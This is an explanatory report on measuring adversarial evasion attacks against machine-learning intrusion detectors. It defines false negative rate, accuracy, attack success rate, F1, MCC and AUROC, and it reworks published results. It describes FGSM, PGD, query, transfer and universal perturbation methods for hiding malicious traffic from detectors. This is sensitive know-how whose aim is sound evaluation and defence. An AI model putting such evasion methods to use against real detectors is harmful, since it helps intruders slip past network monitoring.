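# Measuring adversarial attacks on machine-learning intrusion detectors: false negative rate, accuracy and perturbation budgets

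## Intrusion detectors, evasion attacks and the basic terms

An intrusion detection system (IDS) monitors a network or a single computer and raises an alert when activity looks malicious. Host-based systems run on every machine they protect, while network-based systems need only access to the traffic, so one sensor can cover many machines. The survey *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two older approaches. Signature-based detection matches traffic against patterns from past attacks, which keeps false alarms low but misses new attacks. Anomaly-based detection models normal behaviour and flags departures from it, which can catch unknown attacks but raises more false alarms. Designers have turned to classifiers that learn from examples of traffic, partly because experts have to keep hand-written detection rules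 up to date. In this report, "detector" means such a classifier.

Attackers can respond by changing their traffic until the detector labels it benign. Researchers who test for this usually report results such as "a false negative rate of 90% at ε = 0.03". Understanding such a result requires several definitions, starting with the detector's input.

### From packets to a label

Suppose a client opens a connection to a server, sends 10 packets totalling 1,200 bytes, gets back 8 packets totalling 4,800 bytes, and hangs up after two seconds. (The numbers are invented.) The detectors discussed here never receive those packets. A program such as CICFlowMeter first condenses the connection into a flow, a single record of summary statistics, in which "forward" means the direction from the client to the server. Four of its entries might look like this:

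| Feature | How the program computes it | Raw value | Range in the training data | Scaled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | time from first packet to last | 2,000,000 µs | 0 to 120,000,000 | 0.017 |
| Forward packets | count | 10 | 0 to 1,000 | 0.010 |
| Forward bytes | sum of packet sizes | 1,200 | 0 to 100,000 | 0.012 |
| Bytes per second | (forward + backward bytes) × 10⁶ / duration | 3,000 | 0 to 1,000,000 | 0.003 |

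Bytes per second is calculated from the byte totals and the duration, so nobody can change it without changing one of those. In *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked out eight such formulas for a widely used dataset because the dataset's documentation did not supply them.

The last column exists because raw features differ wildly in size. A duration in microseconds runs into the millions while a packet count may be 3, and a neural network trains badly on such a mixture. Min–max scaling, which Zhang and colleagues use, maps every feature onto the interval from 0 to 1:

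scaled value = (x − min) / (max − min)

Other researchers subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. The choice of method matters a good deal when they measure changes on the resulting scale. With either method, the connection becomes a list of numbers called a feature vector. Zhang and colleagues' vectors have 76 entries.

The detector turns the vector into a score and the score into a label. Zhang and colleagues' detector is a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which it received a reward for each correct label. It has two outputs, one for "benign" and one for "malicious", and the higher output determines the label. A more common design produces one score and compares it with a threshold. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) sets each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on a reserved sample of benign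 flows, so that about 1% of benign flows would raise an alert. A lower threshold would catch more malicious flows but also produce more false alarms.

### Four counts and four rates

By convention the malicious class is the "positive" one, as in a medical test where a positive result is bad news. Comparing the detector's labels with the true ones then gives four counts, which together form the confusion matrix:

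| | Detector labels it malicious | Detector labels it benign |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious flow | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Benign flow | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

A false negative is a missed attack and a false positive is a false alarm. Four rates follow:

- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of malicious flows that the detector flags. Many papers call it recall or the true positive rate.
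- False negative rate (FNR) = FN / (TP + FN), the share of malicious flows that it misses. It equals one minus the detection rate.
- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign flows that it flags.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all flows that it labels correctly.

If a detector flags 190 of the 200 malicious flows in a test set and 8 of the 800 benign ones, its detection rate is 95%, its FNR is 5%, its FPR is 1% and its accuracy is 98.2% (982 of 1,000 flows classified correctly). The detection rate and FNR are calculated only from the malicious flows, and the FPR only from the benign ones. Accuracy is calculated from both, so it also depends on the proportion of each in the test set.

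### Evasion

In this literature, "attack" can mean either an attack on a network, such as a port scan, or an attack on the detector, such as altering the port scan to hide it. This report uses "malicious flows" for the first and "evasion attacks" for the second.

The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Adversarial Machine Learning*, whose current final edition is by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). The report classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur. In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies an input to a trained, deployed model, usually only slightly, so that the model's prediction changes. The modified input is called an adversarial example. A poisoning attack interferes with training, for instance by planting malicious samples in the training data.

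NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on November 9, with comments open until December 18. The draft shifts its focus to attacks on agentic systems and uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the 2025 edition uses "AI". These changes seem to matter little for intrusion detection, since the draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), still lists "evasion" and "data poisoning" as keywords.

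NIST's taxonomy also classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker has little or none, and at most can submit inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its weights. White-box access is a strong assumption for an attacker outside a company's network. Vassilev and colleagues defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case, so the resulting error rates are best read as worst-case results.

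### Following the gradient

The simplest white-box method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the feature vector, y its true label and θ the network's weights. The loss J grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. After training has adjusted θ to lower J, the attack keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise J. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each feature, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. Backpropagation, the routine used to compute gradients during training, computes it quickly. The sign function keeps only the direction, as +1 or −1, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε.

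ε is therefore the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make. In FGSM, it limits the largest change to any single feature, called the L∞ norm or max norm. On the invented scale above, a budget of 0.03 allows the duration to change by up to 3.6 seconds.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes can do damage because their effects add up. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n features, with weights of average size m. Changing one feature by ε shifts the score by about εm. Changing all of them by ε, each in its most harmful direction, shifts it by εmn, which for 76 features is 76 times as much, even though no single feature changes by more than ε. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for the attack to work. Comparisons of budgets should therefore also account for how many features the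 attacker can change. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker alter only five features directly and recompute eight others from them, which leaves much less room than an attack on all 76 at the same ε.

Two versions of the formula are in use. elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, use the untargeted version above, which pushes a flow away from its true label. Zhang and colleagues use a targeted version, which replaces y with "benign" and the plus sign with a minus sign, and so pulls the flow towards the benign label. For a malicious flow and a two-class detector trained on the usual cross-entropy loss, both versions give the same step. They differ on benign flows, which the untargeted version pushes towards "malicious", creating false alarms that have no obvious use to an intruder.

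For a purely linear model one FGSM step is the most damaging change the budget allows. A neural network's loss surface bends, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one halfway along. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many smaller steps and recomputing the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any feature outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The plain form starts from the unaltered flow and is also called the basic iterative method (BIM) or iterative FGSM. Many PGD implementations start from a random point within the budget instead. Zaro ran ten steps, while Zhang and colleagues set α to ε/20 and allowed up to 100 steps.

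### Attacks without the target's gradient

In a transfer attack, an attacker who cannot inspect the detector trains a substitute model, runs FGSM or PGD on it, and sends the resulting adversarial examples to the real detector. This works because models with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same altered input, an earlier finding that Goodfellow and colleagues built on. Vassilev and colleagues give the usual explanation that models trained for the same task learn overlapping decision boundaries. The boundaries may not overlap in a given case, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust.

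Query attacks send inputs to the target detector and use only its outputs. Some need the numerical score, while others need only the final label. Zaro's version, modelled on SimBA, goes through the modifiable features in random order, tries moving each one up or down by ε, and keeps the change whenever the detector's score for "malicious" falls. It stops after two passes. The number of queries matters in practice because a real detector might notice a stream of near-identical probes. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, a figure that covers machine learning in general.

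FGSM and PGD compute a new change for every flow, which is slow when traffic arrives in real time. A universal perturbation is one fixed change, computed in advance and added to every malicious flow. Zhang and colleagues build theirs from a random 0.1% of the training set, about 600 flows. They start with a perturbation of zero and go through the sample. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change a flow's label, they compute an FGSM step for that flow, add it to the perturbation, and trim the result to fit the budget. The procedure needs white-box access only while it runs. Their stronger "customized" variant replaces the usual loss with a correlation between the network's response to the perturbation alone and its response to the altered flow, so that the perturbation comes to dominate the output.

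Zaro notes that ensembles of decision trees remain the strongest and most widely used models on flow features, but they need separate treatment. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the flow has more than 12 forward packets. Going from 10 packets to 11 leaves the score unchanged, while going from 12 to 13 may change it abruptly. The output is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so its gradient is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps. FGSM applied directly would multiply ε by the sign of zero and return the flow unaltered, so a perfect score on such a test would not show that the model is robust. Zaro therefore attacked the trees with transferred examples, with queries, and with a search that reads the thresholds from the trees and tries values just on either side of them.

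### The test data

Three public datasets appear repeatedly. CIC-IDS2017 contains five days of captured traffic that mixes benign flows with labelled denial-of-service floods, port scans, password guessing, botnet traffic and web attacks. The original release contains errors, and Zaro uses a corrected one. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is its larger successor, recorded in a simulated enterprise network. UNSW-NB15 comes from a separate project and includes a wide range of modern attack types, which older benchmarks such as KDD-Cup99 lack.

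### What a typical result looks like

Zhang and colleagues' detector correctly labelled 99.78% of unaltered test flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Under the customized universal perturbation at ε = 0.030, its FNR rose to about 90% and its accuracy fell to about 65%. elShehaby and Matrawy used FGSM at ε = 0.1 to attack a network with one hidden layer on the same dataset. The network's detection rate under attack was 70.0% (an FNR of 30%), and its accuracy was 93.9%. On the corrected CIC-IDS2017, Zaro's convolutional network still detected 90.9% of malicious flows (an FNR of about 9%) under the most damaging attack tried at budgets up to 0.2.

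These three values of ε cannot be compared directly because they are in different units. Zhang and colleagues measure on the 0-to-1 scale, elShehaby and Matrawy in standard deviations, and Zaro in standard deviations of a logarithm. The apparent pattern of larger budgets doing less damage is therefore not a meaningful finding. Even budgets on the same scale can limit different things. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) also uses CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with 76 features scaled from 0 to 1, but its budgets of 0.04 to 0.15 limit the Euclidean length of the whole change (the L2 norm), so its 0.04 is not equivalent to Zhang and colleagues' 0.04.

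The error rates also depend on experimental choices that the figures don't show. Zaro's figure holds at a false positive rate of about 1%, whereas a detector that picks the higher of two outputs has whatever false positive rate results from training. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy depends on a test set in which 38% of flows are malicious, which doesn't indicate the share on an ordinary office network. Their 90% is an average over 80 runs, because the universal perturbation varies with the flows randomly drawn for its starting sample.

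## False negative rate, attack success rate and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues report an FNR of about 90% and an accuracy of about 65% for the same predictions on the same flows. The detector missed about nine in ten malicious flows, and nearly all of its correct predictions were on benign flows, which the attacker had no reason to disguise.

### Accuracy from the two error rates

Let π be the prevalence, the share of test flows that are malicious. A two-class detector can go wrong by missing a malicious flow, and such misses make up a share π·FNR of all flows. It can also raise an alarm on a benign flow, which adds a share (1 − π)·FPR. Everything else is correct:

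accuracy = 1 − π·FNR − (1 − π)·FPR

For the earlier example of 200 malicious and 800 benign flows, with an FNR of 5% and an FPR of 1%, this formula gives an accuracy of 1 − 0.2 × 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.982, which matches the 98.2% found by counting the flows.

Zhang and colleagues' results allow a check on real data. They took two days of traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and merged its three types of malicious flow into one class. For training, they discarded benign flows until each class had 303,749. They left the test set unbalanced, with 240,702 benign and 147,657 malicious flows, so π = 0.38. They trained ten detectors and attacked the one with accuracy closest to the median, so that an unusually good or bad training run would not distort the results.

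That detector's accuracy on unaltered flows is 99.78%, so its FNR is at most about 0.6% (0.22 / 0.38, if every error is a missed malicious flow) and its FPR is at most about 0.35% (if every error is a false alarm). If the attack causes no new false alarms, the last term of the formula stays close to zero and accuracy should be roughly 1 − 0.38·FNR.

| Attack and budget | Reported FNR | Reported accuracy | 1 − 0.38 × FNR |
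|---|---|---|---|
| Plain universal perturbation, ε ≈ 0.003 | 15% | 93% | 94.3% |
| FGSM and BIM, ε = 0.010 to 0.025 | 20% | 93% | 92.4% |
| Plain universal perturbation, ε = 0.025 | 35% | 86% | 86.7% |
| FGSM, BIM and plain universal perturbation, ε ≈ 0.033 to 0.040 | 40% | 85% | 84.8% |
| Customized universal perturbation, ε = 0.025 | 70% | 73% | 73.4% |
| Customized universal perturbation, ε = 0.030 to 0.040 | 90% | 65% | 65.8% |

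The largest gap is 1.3 points, about what one would expect given that Zhang and colleagues report approximate figures. They also tried universal perturbations built from other researchers' loss functions, and those results fit the formula too. One pair reached an FNR of about 75% with an accuracy of 72%, where the formula gives 71.5%. The fit is consistent with their statement that benign flows kept their labels. It also means that the accuracy column adds almost no information once the FNR and π are known.

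If every malicious flow evaded detection and every benign flow kept its correct label, accuracy on this test set would still be 1 − π, or 62%. A program that labelled every flow benign would score the same. The usable range of accuracy is therefore about 62% to 100%, and 65% is close to the bottom.

If a paper gives the FNR and the accuracy but the class mix is hard to find, the formula also gives an upper limit on π of (1 − accuracy) / FNR, apart from rounding. This is only an upper limit because any false alarms would explain part of the lost accuracy. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* reports an FNR of 0.72 with an accuracy of 0.73, and elsewhere 0.28 with 0.90. These pairs give limits of 0.375 and 0.36, close to the 0.38 of Zhang and colleagues' test set. The budget in those experiments limits a different norm, but the calculation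 still applies because perturbations affect the formula only through the predicted labels.

Changing the proportion of malicious flows changes the accuracy, even if the attack is equally effective. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms* (Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras, 2022) reports that only 16.3% of flows in the full CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset are malicious. The table keeps the FNR fixed at 90% and the FPR at zero.

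| Class mix | π | Accuracy at an FNR of 90% | Accuracy if every malicious flow evades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious flows only | 1.00 | 10% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues' training set | 0.50 | 55% | 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues' test set | 0.38 | 66% | 62% |
| All of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.163 | 85% | 84% |
| A network with 1% malicious flows | 0.01 | 99.1% | 99% |

In the last row, an attack that hides nine out of ten malicious flows lowers accuracy by less than one point. A rise in the FPR from zero to 0.91% would lower it by the same amount. On such traffic, a small fall in accuracy could mean either a slight increase in false alarms or the loss of almost all detection.

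### Converting an attack success rate into a false negative rate

The FNR is the share of all malicious flows that the detector misses, including those it would have missed without the attack. The attack success rate (ASR), as defined here, is the share of malicious flows caught before the attack that evade detection afterwards. The two rates generally differ, but Zhang and colleagues can fairly describe the FNR as "reflecting attack success rate" because their detector missed almost nothing before the attack.

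Suppose that flows missed before the attack stay missed. The detector then catches only the flows that it caught before and that failed to evade:

detection rate after = detection rate before × (1 − ASR)

Rewriting this in terms of the FNR gives

FNR after = FNR before + (1 − FNR before) · ASR

Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, publish the counts needed to work through an example. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers on UNSW-NB15 and tested it on 4,937 records of denial-of-service traffic. At a score threshold of 0.30 it flagged 4,788 of them and missed 149, an FNR of 3.0%. Their most successful attack at the largest budget (ε = 0.1 on a normalized scale) used PGD to alter 25 features that describe traffic volume. Of the 4,788 detected records, 3,895 then evaded detection, so the ASR was 81.35%. The FNR after the attack is

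0.030 + 0.970 × 0.8135 = 0.819

or, by counting, (149 + 3,895) / 4,937 = 81.9%. (These are records altered after feature extraction, and nearly all the successful ones broke relationships that real flows obey.)

The calculation assumes that the detector still missed the same 149 records during the attack. If the attack had instead made all 149 detectable, the FNR would be 3,895 / 4,937, or 78.9%. The true figure lies between 78.9% and 81.9%, a range as wide as the FNR before the attack. The assumption therefore hardly matters for a detector that initially misses 3% of malicious records, but it could matter a great deal for one that initially misses 40%.

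The assumption is safer for some attacks than for others. Some attacks stop as soon as the detector labels a flow benign, so they need not alter one that already passes. A universal perturbation changes every malicious flow, including those that already pass, and might push some of those back over the detection threshold. Perturbations computed on a substitute model can also push in the wrong direction. Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, attacked detectors for the messages inside a car and found that perturbation sometimes raised the detection rate. In one case, a detector's detection rate for messages that gradually force a signal down to zero rose from 51% to 67%.

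I would not lean on that jump.

In the same results, a perturbation whose average size rounds to zero accompanies a 17-point rise, so the runs before and after the attack probably also differed in some other way. For another type of malicious message, in which the signal drifts to a random value, the rises were only about one point. Still, any net rise means that the detector caught some messages it had previously missed.

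### What the success rate is a share of

Researchers divide the number of evasions by different totals, so the same result can produce several success rates. The table reuses Espindola and colleagues' 3,895 evasions. Its last row adds 4,937 invented benign records, which the attacker does not alter and the detector labels correctly.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of initially detected malicious records that evade | 3,895 / 4,788 | 81.4% |
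| Share of all malicious records missed after the attack (FNR) | 4,044 / 4,937 | 81.9% |
| Share of all malicious records that go from detected to missed | 3,895 / 4,937 | 78.9% |
| Share of all initially correct records, benign ones included, that become wrong | 3,895 / 9,725 | 40.1% |

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses the definition in the last row, measuring evasion success as the fraction of all initially correct samples, benign or malicious, that become misclassified. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) reports both an ASR over all traffic classes and an "Evasion ASR" over attack classes only, and treats the latter as the one that matters for security operations. For transferred attacks, the mean Evasion ASR ranged from 0.39 on the older NSL-KDD dataset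 to 0.78 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. In that study, the datasets ranked in the same order of vulnerability under both definitions.

Zhang and colleagues use another measure, the fooling rate, to decide when to stop improving a universal perturbation. The fooling rate is the share of all training flows whose label changes. Half of their training flows are benign, so a perturbation that hid every malicious flow and changed no benign labels would have a fooling rate of only about 50%.

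*TAD* (Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues, 2022) describes the success rate as the difference between a model's performance before and after the attack, measured by the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms. FGSM cut one detector's F1 from 98% to 48% on CIC-IDS2017, and PGD cut it from 83% to 38% on NSL-KDD. FGSM looks more successful if the fall is measured in points (50 against 45), but PGD looks more successful if it is measured as a proportion of the starting score (54% against 51%).

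Attack success rate (ASR) is most misleading when its denominator includes malicious flows that the detector was already missing. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras ran query attacks on 50,000 malicious flows and divided the successes by all 50,000. Before any attack, one of their detectors labelled 97% of the flows in the Infiltration category as benign. The reported ASR for Infiltration under NES, a query method, was 76.8%, which is lower than the share already missed. This is probably because they counted a success only if the search converged and the altered flow passed their validity checks.

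Infiltration supplied 5,217 of the 50,000 flows, so it contributed about 8 points to that detector's overall ASR of 16.3%. About half of the reported success came from traffic that needed little or no disguise. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras suggest that poorly detected categories are easier to hide because the model's decision boundaries there are vague. That may be true, but an ASR calculated this way doesn't distinguish between flows that the attack made harder to detect and flows that the detector already missed.

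### Attacks that cause false alarms

Accuracy is more useful when the attacker also alters benign traffic. An intruder who wants to stay hidden gains little from false alarms, but a saboteur might want enough of them to wear down the operators' trust in the detector or set off automatic countermeasures against harmless traffic. The FNR is calculated only from malicious flows, so these false alarms would not change it. They would lower accuracy, possibly below the floor of 1 − π.

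Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, measured both false alarms and missed attacks in cars. A car's electronic control units exchange short messages, called frames, over a shared network, the Controller Area Network (CAN). Each frame carries up to eight bytes of data, and the detectors use those bytes to label each frame separately. Hossain and Moriano tested four tree-based models and a neural network on traffic recorded from a real vehicle, 3.2% of which was malicious. They allowed each byte, which ranges from 0 to 255, to change by at most 1 or at most 5. They computed the changes on a neural network and also used them against the tree-based models.

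They report two success rates instead of one, both over altered frames only. The false-alarm ASR is the FPR, and the missed-attack ASR is the FNR, each measured after the attack. The false-alarm rate never rose above 1.8%, but missed attacks were far more common. In the recordings where the malicious frames switched off the reverse lights, PGD with changes of up to 5 gave missed-attack rates between 95% and 99.7% for the tree-based models and 86% for the neural network.

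Accuracy alone would hide how many altered malicious frames the random forest, one of the tree-based models, missed. It missed 99.7% of them but raised almost no false alarms. Since malicious frames made up 5.6% of those recordings, its accuracy at that proportion would still be about 94%.

These success rates include frames that the detector already missed before perturbation, so they need to be compared with the original miss rate. The same random forest missed 44% of the unaltered reverse-light frames. Its missed-attack ASR of 45% under FGSM is therefore almost entirely original error, whereas the rise to 99.7% under PGD is an effect of the perturbation.

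In another set of recordings, with forged engine temperatures, the neural network's missed-attack ASR was 100%, but the network had already missed all 88 malicious frames before any were altered. Hossain and Moriano present the 100% as a complete failure under attack, though it comes from only six altered frames. They discarded altered frames that broke the protocol's rules, which can leave very few to count.

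Longari and colleagues, by contrast, report mainly the detection rate. Their attacker alters only malicious messages, so they argue that the detector's behaviour on legitimate traffic stays the same and that counts of true negatives and false positives say nothing about the attack. This is a good argument for pure evasion, and it applies equally to flows that a detector labels one at a time. It is weaker for some of their own detectors, which read windows of 40 messages. A legitimate message that follows a malicious one may share a window with it, so altering the malicious message could change the legitimate one's score. Checking the FPR after the attack would show whether the argument holds for these detectors.

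### Detectors with more than two labels

Some detectors raise an alarm and also name the type of attack. Accuracy then counts a third kind of error, in which the detector mistakes one type of attack for another. This might send an operator looking for the wrong problem, but the alarm still goes off.

Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras trained the same network designs on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with two labels and with 15 (benign and 14 types of attack). Their simplest network had an accuracy of 98.7% with two labels and 98.4% with 15. The 15-label version labelled 54% of one slow denial-of-service attack as password guessing against a file server, and 97% of Infiltration as benign. An error of either kind lowers accuracy by the same amount, but only labelling an attack as benign lets it through unnoticed.

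The paper's table of predicted against true labels distinguishes malicious flows labelled benign from those given the wrong attack label. When each attack type is weighted by its number of flows in the dataset, the network mislabelled about 9% of malicious flows, including about 6% that it labelled benign. That 6% is the FNR as used here, and Infiltration flows account for nearly all of it.

Readers can also use accuracy to catch reporting errors. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras write that another of their networks mislabelled almost all traffic from a flooding tool called HOIC. That traffic makes up 4.1% of the dataset, so this mistake alone would have kept accuracy below 96%, but they report 98.3%. In their table, the mislabelled traffic is a much rarer type of flood, which is consistent with the reported accuracy.

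An evasion test on a detector with several attack labels has to specify which wrong labels count as success, because an untargeted attack may only turn one alarm into another. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras required the label "benign". Their most successful query attack then succeeded 27.3% of the time on average with 15 labels and 30.9% with two. Results varied widely between networks. With 15 labels instead of two, the rate rose from 21.9% to 34.8% for one network and fell from 35.2% to 16.5% for another. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* defines its Evasion ASR by counting attack samples that become misclassified. Taken literally, that includes an attack that the classifier mistakes for a different attack.

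### F1 and the Matthews correlation

Two other summary scores are common because they are harder to inflate with benign traffic. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 does not include true negatives. At an FNR of 90% with no false alarms, F1 is 0.18 whether 38% or 1% of the flows are malicious, while accuracy is 66% in the first case and 99% in the second. When there are false alarms, F1 also varies with the class mix.

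FNR cannot be calculated from F1 alone. Debicha and colleagues report an F1 of 48% under FGSM, which could come from a detector that catches 32% of malicious flows with no false alarms, or from one that catches all of them but about two-thirds of its alarms are false.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

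The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for perfect labels, 0 for labels no better than chance and −1 for labels that are always wrong. At an FNR of 90% with no false alarms, it is 0.25 on Zhang and colleagues' class mix and 0.31 at a prevalence of 1%. It varies with prevalence but is low in both cases.

Hossain and Moriano chose the MCC because so little of their traffic is malicious, and they argue that F1 can overstate a detector's performance by favouring the majority class. This criticism is fair when F1 includes the benign class, but not when it is calculated for malicious frames alone. They use F1 instead for one type of attack, where it is close to 1 throughout. No altered malicious frame of that type passed their validity filter, so the score presumably reflects benign frames and is not evidence that the detector resists evasion.

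Their MCC values also can't be checked against their error rates. For one decision tree under FGSM, they list a false-alarm rate of 0.6% and a missed-attack rate of 1.8%, which would give an MCC of about 0.90 at that dataset's class mix, but they list an MCC of 0.117. They calculated the two rates on benign-only and malicious-only subsets and the MCC on the full test set, so the figures evidently come from different evaluations.

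## Thresholds, false alarms and the unit that is counted

A detector that flags every flow has an FNR of zero, and no evasion attack can raise that rate. But the detector also flags every benign flow, so an FNR means little without the FPR.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the trade-off with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate (FPR) as the threshold moves. Every curve runs from 0% on both axes, where the detector flags nothing, to 100% on both, where it flags everything. Flagging half of all flows at random gives 50% on both. A detection rate of 50% is therefore worthless at an FPR of 50%, but could be very useful at an FPR of 0.1%.

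### Moving the threshold

Suppose a detector's scores for benign flows follow a bell curve centred on 0, and its scores for malicious flows follow one centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. An evasion attack then lowers every malicious score by 2. (These numbers are invented.) The operator could choose any of three thresholds:

| Threshold | FPR | FNR before the attack | FNR after the attack |
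|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 4.7% | 63% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 18% | 86% |

The detector and the attack are the same in every row, yet one researcher could correctly report an FNR of 24% and another 86%. The attack success rate could likewise be 23%, 61% or 83%. Attack tests should therefore set every detector to the same FPR, or the one with the loosest threshold may look the most robust.

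The problem also arises without an attacker. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, recovered error counts from published tests of intrusion detectors. In a test by Elsedimy and colleagues, with 9,251 benign and 11,332 malicious samples, a quantum support vector machine had an FPR of 3.3% and a detection rate of 93.7%, while a random forest had an FPR of 6.9% and a detection rate of 94.0%. The quantum model raised 328 fewer false alarms but missed 31 more attacks. The random forest might have achieved a similar result with a higher threshold, so comparing the models at one threshold each can't show which is better.

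### Fixing the false positive rate

Zaro avoids this problem by giving every detector the same target FPR. The experiment starts from the corrected CIC-IDS2017 and removes 384,774 flows, nearly all of them exact duplicates, which leaves about 1.7 million flows with 82 numeric features. It then trains four detectors to separate benign from malicious flows. Two are ensembles of decision trees (a random forest and XGBoost), and the others are a convolutional network and a small transformer, which uses attention to weigh the features against one another.

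For each run, Zaro draws 80,000 benign flows for training, another 20,000 for setting the threshold and 40,000 for testing. Each of six attack families contributes up to 15,000 training flows and 5,000 test flows. About 200 of the 20,000 threshold-setting flows fall above the 99th-percentile threshold. Zaro runs the whole procedure, including sampling and training, five times with different random seeds.

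On test flows from the same capture days, every detector had a false positive rate within 0.1 percentage points of the 1% target and caught at least 99.9% of unaltered malicious flows. Zaro treats these detection rates as an upper limit because flows from one attack session have almost identical statistics, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and some in the test set.

Zaro therefore repeated the test with three of the detectors, training on the earliest 70% of each family's flows and testing on the latest 30%. The FPR rose to 1.4% for XGBoost and to 1.6% for the random forest and the convolutional network. An operator who had planned for 1% would get 40% to 60% more false alarms. The convolutional network's detection rate also fell, from 99.9% to 96.2%, so the drift raised both of its error rates. A paper that gives an FNR "at 1% FPR" should also give the FPR it measured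 on the test flows, because the 1% may only have been a target.

Some detectors use a stricter rule, setting the threshold at the highest score of any benign validation sample. The amount of validation data then determines the FPR. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, point out that if benign validation and test scores have the same distribution, a benign test sample exceeds the highest of N validation scores with probability 1/(N + 1). A thousand validation samples would give an FPR of about 0.1%, and a hundred thousand would give about 0.001%. When Moon and colleagues used only part of one trained model's validation data and left its test scores unchanged, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464.

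The threshold also has to come from data outside the test set. Moon and colleagues found that the released code for one detector, Magic, sets its threshold using the labelled test results. An operator could not do this, because traffic has no labels when it arrives.

A small benign test set limits what anyone can conclude about a low FPR. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues give the example of a detector that raised no false alarms on 442 benign samples. Even if those samples were independent and the threshold had been fixed beforehand, the 95% upper limit on the detector's true FPR would be 0.675%. On a network with a million benign flows a day, that rate would produce 6,750 false alarms daily. The same calculation for Zaro's 40,000 benign test flows gives an upper limit of about 0.0075% if none raised an alarm. Flows from the same session are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger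 than these limits suggest.

### The area under the curve

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the detection rate averaged over all FPRs from 0% to 100%. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious flow scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for random scores.

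FPRs below 1% make up only one hundredth of the average, so a detector could catch 10% of malicious flows at an FPR of 1%, catch all of them at any higher FPR, and still have an AUROC of 0.991. In the invented example above, the attack lowers the AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.921, but it raises the FNR at an FPR of 1% from 5% to 63%.

Zaro found a similar gap in real data. When trained without port scans, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on them but detected only about 10% at an FPR of 1%. Most port scans scored higher than most benign flows but lower than the highest-scoring 1%. Zaro also tested an isolation forest, which learns only from benign flows and flags unusual ones. It had an AUROC of 0.883 on distributed denial-of-service traffic but detected almost none of it.

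The gap can be wider still when attacks are rare and the threshold is strict. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that monitor the processes on a computer using a provenance graph, a map of which processes touched which files and network connections. On one dataset, the detector Magic had an AUROC of 0.997 but found practically no attack processes at its threshold. That AUROC means an attack process outranks 99.7% of benign ones on average, so among a million benign processes, about 3,000 would still rank above it.

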